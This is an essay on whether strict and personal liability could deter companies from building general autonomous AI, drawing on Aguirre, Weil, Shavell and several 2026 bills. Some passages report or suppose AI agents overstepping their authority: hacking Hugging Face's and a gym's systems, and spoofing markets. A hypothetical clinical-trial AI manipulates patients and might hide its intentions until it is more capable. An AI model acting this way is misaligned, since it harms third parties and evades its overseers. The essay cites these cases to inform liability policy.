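# Strict and Personal Liability for Developers of General Autonomous AI as a Means of Preventing Its Development

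## What the liability proposals are and the law they build on

Proposals for developer liability would make companies that build general autonomous AI legally responsible for the harm it does. Some versions would also hold the people who run those companies responsible. General autonomous AI here means AI that is highly capable, broad in scope and able to act with little human direction. Under existing law, a careless company already has to pay for some of the damage it causes. The proposals would go further, either by removing the need to prove carelessness or by penalizing individuals. Their most ambitious supporters want not only safer products but also liability severe enough that the people leading the development of these systems choose not to pursue it.

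The standard economic argument for liability is that a company building a risky system keeps the profits, but strangers bear much of the loss if it causes harm. Making the company bear that loss changes its calculation before it starts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a moderate version of this argument, in which liability is a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, put it more bluntly at a hearing on 30 September 2026. He wants AI companies to live by the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", and predicted that developers facing such a rule would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The main difficulty with liability as a means of prevention is that making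 developers more attentive falls far short of making them stop.

### The legal terms

Liability for accidents is usually fault-based, so the claimant (the person suing) has to show negligence (carelessness), recklessness or intent. A driver who dents a parked car because he was looking at his phone must pay for the repair. If he hit it because his tyre burst through no neglect of his own, the parked car's owner bears the loss.

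Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger in the garden is liable for a neighbour's injuries even if the fence was sound and the gate was locked, though the neighbour still has to prove that the tiger caused them. US common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Blasting is the usual example of these activities, which pose a serious risk even when people take reasonable care.

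Joint and several liability applies when more than one party causes the same harm. Suppose a plumber and a tiler together cause a leak that ruins the ceiling of the flat below. The neighbour downstairs can collect the whole repair bill from either one, and whoever pays can then recover the other's share, which is known as contribution. If the tiler has gone bankrupt, the plumber rather than the neighbour bears the loss of the tiler's share. The rule matters for AI because one company may train a base model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished agent.

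Personal liability falls on an individual, not only on the company. A company is legally a separate person and normally pays its debts from its own assets, so its directors and shareholders do not owe damages merely because the company does. But a restaurant manager who orders staff to chain the fire exit shut can personally owe damages to diners hurt in a fire.

All of this concerns civil law, in which the injured party sues for compensation. In a criminal case the state prosecutes in order to punish, possibly with prison. The standard of proof is higher, and the prosecutor must usually prove something about the accused's state of mind. That last requirement is hard to meet when the act was committed by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter means guilty knowledge) describes a trading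 agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing, a form of market manipulation, is legal and then does it on a large scale. Spoofing is a felony that carries up to ten years in prison, but no human in the example acted knowingly. At worst, somebody was negligent in missing the agent's error, and negligence does not make a person guilty under a statute that requires knowledge or wilfulness.

Civil law also has a gap, because it depends on someone choosing to sue. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider AI ecosystem. A deterrent that relies on victims' lawsuits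 is therefore weakest where the victims do business with the developer. The same article finds no criminal offence that clearly covers what the agents did.

### Aguirre's plan

The case for using liability to keep companies from building general autonomous AI comes mainly from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and, according to the essay's website, a co-founder and the Executive Director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The essay gives his own opinions, not the institute's official position. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. He wants governments to prevent both, at least until developers can show that the systems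 would stay under control, and he proposes four measures.

Compute accounting would require developers to report the computing power used by every model above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs) in training, or above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation. Compute caps would set hard limits, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Enhanced liability would impose strict, joint and several liability for creating and operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system, with exemptions for systems that are weaker, narrower, more passive or demonstrably safe. Safety regulation would require licences in tiers. The least capable models would need only notification, while the most capable would need quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development.

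Aguirre aims the caps at superintelligence and the liability rule at AGI. For superintelligence, he wants a clear limit that governments can verify through the few companies that make advanced chips. He has no such limit for AGI. He grants that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether or when AGI exists, and that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. Liability needs less precision in advance, because a legislature can impose heavy liability on a loosely defined kind of system and let each developer decide how close to come to building one. The vague definition may deter cautious companies, but a determined company could contest it in court.

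Aguirre's other reason for relying on liability is speed. Strong regulation takes time and meets industry opposition. He counts about three and a half years from when the European Union's AI Act was proposed to when it entered into force, and he recalls that most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill he considers mild. Developers, by contrast, are already liable for damage they cause. He argues that a legislature could immediately raise that liability for the riskiest systems and let detailed standards develop afterwards. Once regulation is in place, developers could earn an exemption from the higher liability by complying with it.

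This argument is only partly convincing. Aguirre's liability rule also needs a new statute, which the companies that fought SB 1047 would presumably oppose. Most of the exemptions depend on safety cases (documented arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low), and his appendix requires an agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, to approve them. Liability does have the advantage that it can start before anyone has written the technical standards, but it doesn't delay the political fight.

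Aguirre expects companies to "simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable, because "their own leadership are the parties at risk". He calls this outcome likely and says he hopes for it, but gives no figures. In case liability doesn't deter them, he wants the statute to let judges issue injunctions ordering a stop to activities that are clearly in the danger zone.

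Aguirre argues for going beyond the ordinary rule that a company pays when it is at fault, because fault will be hard to trace and assign. AI systems are complex, nobody fully understands how they operate, and many parties may have contributed to a dangerous one. Aguirre also expects lawsuits to take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to such large companies. Strict liability addresses the difficulty of proving fault, and joint and several liability addresses the number of possible defendants. Neither would shorten lawsuits much, because claimants must still prove what caused the harm. To address the problem of small fines, Aguirre proposes personal liability for executives.

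In the detailed version of his regime, executives and board members are personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. Strict liability therefore falls only on the company. An executive who oversaw a careful project that nevertheless went badly wrong would owe nothing personally. This weakens the plan, because if leaders' fear of personal liability is what keeps a company from building AGI, that fear depends on the kind of liability that is hardest to prove.

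Aguirre concedes that liability is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for protecting the public against the large-scale dangers of a new technology, and that AI will need comprehensive regulation by empowered agencies, as aviation and medicines have. In his plan, liability covers the years before those agencies exist and supports them afterwards.

The idea has nevertheless reached lawmakers in that form. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It contains no compute caps or licensing, and its stated aim is more modest than stopping AGI. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's accompanying summary, promises a powerful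 incentive to make models safe before release. One author therefore proposes the same legal rule to stop AGI that another proposes to improve frontier models, and evidence that it improves models would not show that it stops AGI.

Other writers would instead reduce developers' liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil liability for wrongs other than breach of contract) when customers misuse their models. Both schemes offer relief from liability in return for evidence of safety. Aguirre would first raise liability, whereas Ball starts from the existing level, so his scheme would attract developers only if they already find that level uncomfortable.

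### What US developers face today

The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that no federal statute covers liability for AI agents, but that several older bodies of law apply to what the agents do. According to Axios, a man in Australia sent an AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone who already had one. To see how the older laws would apply, suppose this had happened in the United States and the person who was removed wanted compensation.

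She could not sue the agent, which is not a legal person. The man could not escape liability by blaming it either, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its own chatbot. But this principle applies first to the user, so a claimant needs another legal theory to hold the developer liable.

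Her most obvious claim is negligence. She would argue that the developer released something it knew or should have known was risky, without reasonable safeguards. The company holds the evidence for that, such as what testing revealed and which protections it considered and rejected. The Future of Life Institute calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" for victims of frontier AI. That is an advocate's phrase, and courts can order a company to hand over documents, but the company does know more than she does.

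Product liability avoids part of the problem, because the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. The claimant must still show the defect and persuade the court that the thing is a product. American law is unsettled on whether AI qualifies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed, which Dickinson Wright reads as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a summary of a separate model bill on product liability, maintains that courts are still unsure. The two readings are compatible, since permission to proceed is not a finding of liability and one trial court does not bind the others. Congress could settle the matter by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley,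 Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

Hacking law is an awkward fit, although it looks like the closest match. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they have at least $5,000 in losses, but it covers intentional access without authorisation. It is not clear that a company intended the access if it did not know its agent was breaking into a system.

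Litigants are testing these rules anyway, and Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI. In one, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting its claims. In the other, Florida's attorney general is suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a consumer protection theory, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Plaintiffs can therefore sue a named executive and ask a court to halt development without a new statute, though they may well need one to win.

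The law firm reports that the updated contract terms of one of the biggest agent builders make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause does not normally bind an injured stranger, but it can determine which company ultimately pays, and a developer that can pass the cost to its customers has less reason to change its behavior. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability under the act.

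American developers already face fault-based claims and may also face product liability. The ARCH Act would add strict liability by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, while leaving negligence and product liability claims in place. Aguirre compares his own strict liability proposal to the strict rules for carriers of explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste. The comparison supports the idea that some dangers justify liability without fault, but it gives less support to the idea that such liability would prevent AI development, because companies still transport gasoline under those rules.

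### The main texts

Besides Aguirre's essay and the ARCH Act, the proposals include three bills from the autumn of 2026, two of which rely on prohibition. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill.

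The American counterpart comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but Stoll writes in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that he plans to introduce it. Both bans concern superintelligence, so a developer could build AGI in Aguirre's sense without violating their central prohibition.

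The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is narrower still and covers hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. This is a fault standard, although Hawley's slogan about breaking and paying describes strict liability.

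| Text | Author and date | Civil or criminal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre, March 2025 | Civil, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases | Policy essay |
| ARCH Act | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Civil | Model bill for US states |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | ControlAI; introduced by Alex Sobel, September 2026 | Prohibition, with monitoring and control powers | Private member's bill without government support |
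| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, September 2026 | Criminal, plus the "corporate death penalty" | Reported as introduced, though accounts differ |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, October 2026 | Civil and criminal | Reported as introduced; not passed |

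## Estimating whether liability would stop a developer

Whether liability would cost a developer enough to stop it from building general autonomous AI depends on a few quantities. Rough estimates are enough to show which ones matter.

### The deterrence condition

A developer that cares only about money holds back if

**p × q × min(H, A) > B**

Here p is the chance that the system causes a catastrophe, q is the chance that the victims then win their claim, H is the harm in dollars, and A is the value of the assets a court can reach. B is the private gain, the extra profit from building this system instead of something safer. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of H and A, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

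In an invented example, a developer has $500 billion in reachable assets and expects to gain $20 billion from a project. It estimates a 1% chance that the project causes a catastrophe, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, counting a million deaths at $10 million each. The expected loss to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the developer's gain. But the developer's expected cost is only 1% × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 8%.

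The relevant p is the developer's own estimate. The table varies it and leaves the other figures alone.

| Developer's estimate of p | Expected social loss | Expected private cost | Decision if B = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.25 billion | Proceeds |
| 1% | $100 billion | $2.5 billion | Proceeds |
| 5% | $500 billion | $12.5 billion | Proceeds |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $25 billion | Holds back |
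| 25% | $2.5 trillion | $62.5 billion | Holds back |

With these figures, the expected harm exceeds the developer's gain as soon as p passes 0.2%. Between 0.2% and 8%, the developer proceeds with a project that it expects to do more harm than it earns. (Customers would benefit too, so society's break-even point is probably somewhat higher than 0.2%.)

Strict liability works mainly by raising q, since victims no longer have to prove carelessness. If it made every claim succeed, the threshold would fall from 8% to 4%, but a developer that believes the risk is 1% would still proceed. If two companies were equally responsible, joint and several liability would make each liable for the whole $10 trillion of damage. In this example, that would change nothing for either company, because its own half, $5 trillion, is already ten times its assets.

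Delay weakens the threat further. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years, and if a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a judgment seven years away weighs about half as much as one due today. That alone would double the threshold to 16%.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

In the example, H could double to $20 trillion without changing the developer's decision. This is the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) illustrates it with a person who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of damage. For that person, a $100,000 judgment is no worse than a $30,000 one. The paper's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

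Limited assets distort a company's decisions about whether to do something risky and how carefully to do it. Shavell concluded that when a company's assets are less than the harm it could do, negligence can make it more careful than strict liability does, which is awkward for supporters of strict liability.

Suppose a firm with $100 million could cause a $1 billion accident. The chance of the accident is 10%, or 2% if the firm spends $9 million on precautions. The precautions are worthwhile for society because they cut the expected harm from $100 million to $20 million. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose $10 million without the precautions and about $11 million with them (the $9 million plus a 2% chance of losing everything else), so it doesn't take them. Under negligence, spending the $9 million frees the firm from liability, so it spends the money.

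Negligence liability has little effect on whether a company takes up a risky activity. A company that takes due care owes nothing, however much harm it causes, so this liability gives it no reason to stay out. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance and tort law, gives the example of running someone over in his SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way and not to ask whether it was reasonable to train a poorly understood system at all.

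Aguirre therefore has good reason to choose strict liability, since he wants companies not to develop general autonomous AI at all. A careful company can ignore the threat of a negligence suit, but it has to count the cost of strict liability up to the limit of its assets. But a company that goes ahead anyway may take less care than it would under a negligence rule.

Large companies do run out of money in this way. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists three that faced clean-up claims from the US Environmental Protection Agency of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims.

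Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that it could bankrupt many of the startups. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. That valuation is out of date, as Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, relayed a report that the company was seeking funding at more than four times that value.

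Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, was not the industry's main problem. He is probably right for a $20 billion loss. But no company on his list could pay for a $10 trillion loss, and losses of that size are the reason for wanting to stop AGI. A high valuation also offers less protection than it seems to, because much of it reflects hopes for future profit. If a company's system killed a million people, its share price would collapse before any claims reached court.

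A legislature could require companies to show, before they start, that they could pay for the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements may undesirably keep parties with few assets out of an activity, but that effect would suit someone who wants to prevent AGI. A requirement of $10 trillion in assets would amount to a ban, because no company could meet it.

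Weil points out that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still leave no working courts to hear a claim. In either case, q in the deterrence condition is zero. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages have no effect on most of the danger, whatever rule the legislature chooses.

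### What the developer believes and what it hopes to win

Two of the quantities depend largely on the developer's own judgment. One is p, and the companies most likely to build a dangerous system are the ones that think it is safe. Suppose the true risk is 10% and five companies estimate it at 3%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 17%. Their average estimate is correct, but with the figures used above, the three companies with the highest estimates hold back and the other two proceed, now with fewer competitors. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who most overestimates what the prize is worth. He expects the most successful AI developers to be those that most underestimate the risk. Liability doesn't correct the error, because each developer multiplies the damages by its own mistaken estimate.

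Some leaders of AI companies give high estimates, though. Trout's 2025 article reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. In the table, a developer with that estimate holds back, but Anthropic is one of the leading developers. One explanation is that Amodei's figure covers all AGI, not only Anthropic's. Another is that damages would mean little after a catastrophe of that size. A company that expected a rival to cause the same disaster would avoid none of the losses by holding back.

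The most likely explanation is that B is far larger than $20 billion. In the example, the developer's expected payment can't exceed q × A, or $250 billion, so a larger gain would outweigh liability even if catastrophe were certain. Companies valued at hundreds of billions of dollars on the basis of what investors expect future AI to earn could plausibly hope for gains of that size. Investors' optimism gives victims more assets to claim, but it also raises B.

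Competition raises B further, because a company that stops may lose its existing business as well as the new profit. Trout argues that for many AI startups, the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, not a rare catastrophe years away. He adds that industry leaders describe the race to AGI in existential terms, and that one should assume they mean it. He asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident, and he answers no. This thought experiment proves little, but it fits the arithmetic. If B is in the hundreds of billions, a possible loss of $80 billion is too small to make a company stop.

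Malo Bourgon, a supporter of a ban, draws a similar conclusion. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. In 2026 testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca, he called liability "a useful tool" and thought it reasonable for makers of increasingly powerful general systems to bear some of it. But he said it would not "ultimately solve the incentives for racing for superintelligence". He prefaced his answer by saying that he was a little outside his field.

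Liability that applied to every competitor would somewhat reduce the pressure to race, because each company would have less reason to fear that the others would continue if it held back. In the example with five companies, though, one optimistic company would be enough to keep the race going.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil has the most developed answer to the problem of uncollectable damages. Courts cannot make a company pay after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts, so he would make it pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it had risked such a catastrophe. The injured person would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss and which Weil would base on the catastrophe that could have happened.

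Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. Weil thinks they were lucky that it revealed the problem while the damage was still limited, because a system more aware of its situation might have behaved well until it could do something much worse.

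In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each claimant's share:

**S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)**

N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is the amount of harm for which nobody could collect damages, multiplied by its probability. C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's own loss and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss of everyone who can claim. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury relates to the catastrophe. E<sub>P</sub>, the elasticity, is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

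Suppose the trial system also carried the 1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe from the earlier example, so that N is $100 billion. If the patients lost $50 million in total and one of them lost $1 million, her share is a fiftieth. If her injury had average elasticity, she would receive $2 billion in punitive damages, and all the patients together would receive $100 billion. If her injury had an elasticity of 0.2 and the average were 1, her award would fall to $400 million.

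Whether this would stop the developer depends on how likely such a warning shot is. Suppose the chance is 20%. With q at 0.5, the developer expects to pay 20% × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $10 billion, in punitive damages. Adding the $2.5 billion from before brings the total to $12.5 billion, still less than its $20 billion gain. The developer runs the risk of catastrophe every time but pays for it only in the one case in five that produces a warning shot. To charge for the whole risk, courts would have to multiply the award by five, to $500 billion, which is everything the company owns. The developer would then expect to pay $50 billion in punitive damages, more than its gain, and would hold back.

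Weil's text allows either version. He defines C<sub>T</sub> as the total *expected* compensable harm, which would produce the larger award, but he also suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which would produce the smaller one. A legislature that adopted his formula would have to choose between them, and in this example whether the project goes ahead depends on that choice.

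With the larger award, deterrence depends on how likely the developer thinks a warning shot is, rather than how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The developer holds back if it thinks a warning shot is more than 8% likely, even if it thinks a catastrophe is only 1% likely. This is a considerable improvement, and it could deter even a company that doesn't believe there is a risk of catastrophe, provided the company expects the court to believe there is.

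Weil acknowledges that the proposal depends on there being plenty of warning shots. If there are 1,000 for every uninsurable catastrophe, he calculates, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only 10, punitive damages probably won't make developers reduce the most extreme risks. His account of the clinical trial suggests there might be few, because a more capable system might hide its intentions. The number of warning shots could therefore fall as the danger grew.

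Liability could also give companies strong incentives to prevent small accidents that would serve as warnings while doing little about catastrophic risk, as Weil accepts in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. This is why his formula includes elasticity. A court that measured it correctly would reduce the damages for injuries that have little to do with the larger danger, so the company would gain less by preventing only those. But elasticity is hard to measure, because the court would have to know how much a given precaution reduces the chance of something that has never happened.

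Estimating N is even harder. Weil proposes that evaluators look at each route to catastrophe, estimate whether the system could take it and whether it would, and add up the results. The total would be a lower bound because evaluators would miss some routes. The jury would have to ignore the accident itself and ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated N to be when the developer trained or released the system. Weil concedes that there may be no single correct figure. A tenfold error in N changes the award tenfold, and experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by more than that.

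American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The punitive damages in the example are 2,000 times the compensation.

Weil lists further limits on liability. For example, nobody could sue a company for publishing research that helped competitors catch up and made them all careless, even if it had increased the danger. Still, he gives liability a larger role than many other writers do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, which is close to Aguirre's view. Weil (2024) disagrees with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

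Weil also has a different goal from Aguirre, who wants AGI to wait until developers can show that it is safe. Weil wants developers to pay for the risks they create and then decide for themselves whether to proceed. He expects them to continue at roughly the same pace unless the expected liability starts to rival the benefits, so his proposal would stop only projects that developers no longer thought worthwhile. Trout's goal in his 2024 paper also differs from Aguirre's. He recommends capping liability, partly because a cap far above about $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers any more careful. He considers that reduction a drawback, although campaigners against AGI would welcome it.

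### Evidence from other industries

No AI developer has yet faced liability on this scale, so the evidence comes from elsewhere. Most of it suggests that liability makes companies behave better without making them leave the business.

The most detailed study of what happens when liability gets weaker is Akey and Appel's. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company has to pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. The decision changed little in regions where courts had already applied a narrow rule, but it gave parents new protection in other regions. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the decision, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They made these comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals.

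Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, as the judgment-proof problem predicts. But Akey and Appel found no meaningful change in output or employment. They suggest this is because clean-up and abatement costs often do not rise with output.

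*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times, and finds that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, which can avoid paying full damages because they have few assets, may have specialized in the riskier processes.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether large companies avoid liability by spinning off hazardous work. When a hazard causes disease many years after exposure, a large company has time to hand the dangerous work to a small one, which may have no assets left by the time anyone sues. The paper analyzed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. It linked those changes to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and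 concluded that such spin-offs may be a significant problem. The evidence is mixed, since *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, and small firms can enter an industry for other reasons.

A frontier developer would find it harder to avoid liability by working through a small company, because training the largest models takes more money than a small company has. It could still leave the riskiest steps to others, for instance by letting a thinly funded firm turn its model into an autonomous agent. A statute that imposed liability only for that last step would encourage this.

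Personal liability seems to affect decision-makers more strongly. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Compared with other banks, those run by these bankers borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

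This supports Aguirre's idea that leaders act differently when their own money is at risk. In a research brief based on an earlier version of the paper, Koudijs and colleagues also looked for harm to the wider economy by examining which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, then an expensive new technology. Adoption did not depend on whether the local banks' presidents had married before or after the laws changed. The bankers with more to lose avoided bad loans but kept lending, so the result is more encouraging for making bankers prudent than for using personal liability to stop a new technology.

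Studies of innovation bear more directly on whether liability would stop development, and their results vary. Trout cites W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) for the finding that raising liability can encourage innovation over one range and discourage it over another. A legislature that set liability too low could therefore increase AI research, some of it presumably on safety.

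Medical devices are the clearest case of a chilling effect. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. The deterrence condition offers a plausible explanation. A large chemical company has a lot to lose in court, so A is large. If it also earns little from selling material for implants, B is small, and it can stop selling to that market.

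Shared liability might do the same to some of an AI developer's suppliers, such as a company that sells it specialized data as a minor part of its business. It would be less likely to work on chip makers and cloud companies, the suppliers that matter most, because they earn a great deal from AI, even though they also have large assets to lose.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* finds that in the categories of medical device that attracted lawsuits, both the companies being sued and their competitors became less likely to introduce new products, but their patenting did not slow. An AI developer that responded in the same way would continue its research and build more capable systems, but delay selling them. This would not achieve Aguirre's aim, and a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

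### When liability did drive companies out

Liability has come close to shutting down two American industries. The first made childhood vaccines. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

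Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. It set up a compensation fund for injured children, paid for by a tax on each dose, and required families to apply to the fund before they could sue. It also restricted the grounds for suing the manufacturer afterwards, and the vaccine stayed on the market.

American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Small planes stay in service for decades, so a manufacturer could be sued over one it had built thirty years earlier. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. Falling demand and a large stock of used planes also contributed to the decline. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over accidents involving planes and parts more than 18 years old, and Cessna then resumed production.

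So liability can make companies abandon a product, even one that is legal and in demand. But vaccine and aircraft makers faced a steady stream of claims, each small enough to pay, so p was close to 1 and the limit on their assets hardly mattered. Their profits were also modest. If general autonomous AI caused frequent, provable injuries, liability might make its developers abandon it too. It is much less likely to do so if the main danger is a single disaster that may never happen and the potential profits are enormous.

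Congress protected both industries after companies had begun to leave them, and it has protected others too. Weil notes that Congress capped the liability of nuclear plants in 1957, and that in 2005 it shielded gun manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. AI developers have many more customers than Cessna had, and they can argue that the country needs their products for its economy and its defence.

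If a developer thinks there is an even chance that Congress will remove the liability before a catastrophe occurs, q in the original example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the developer holds back only if it believes p is above 16%.

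## Deciding which AI systems are covered and what earns an exemption

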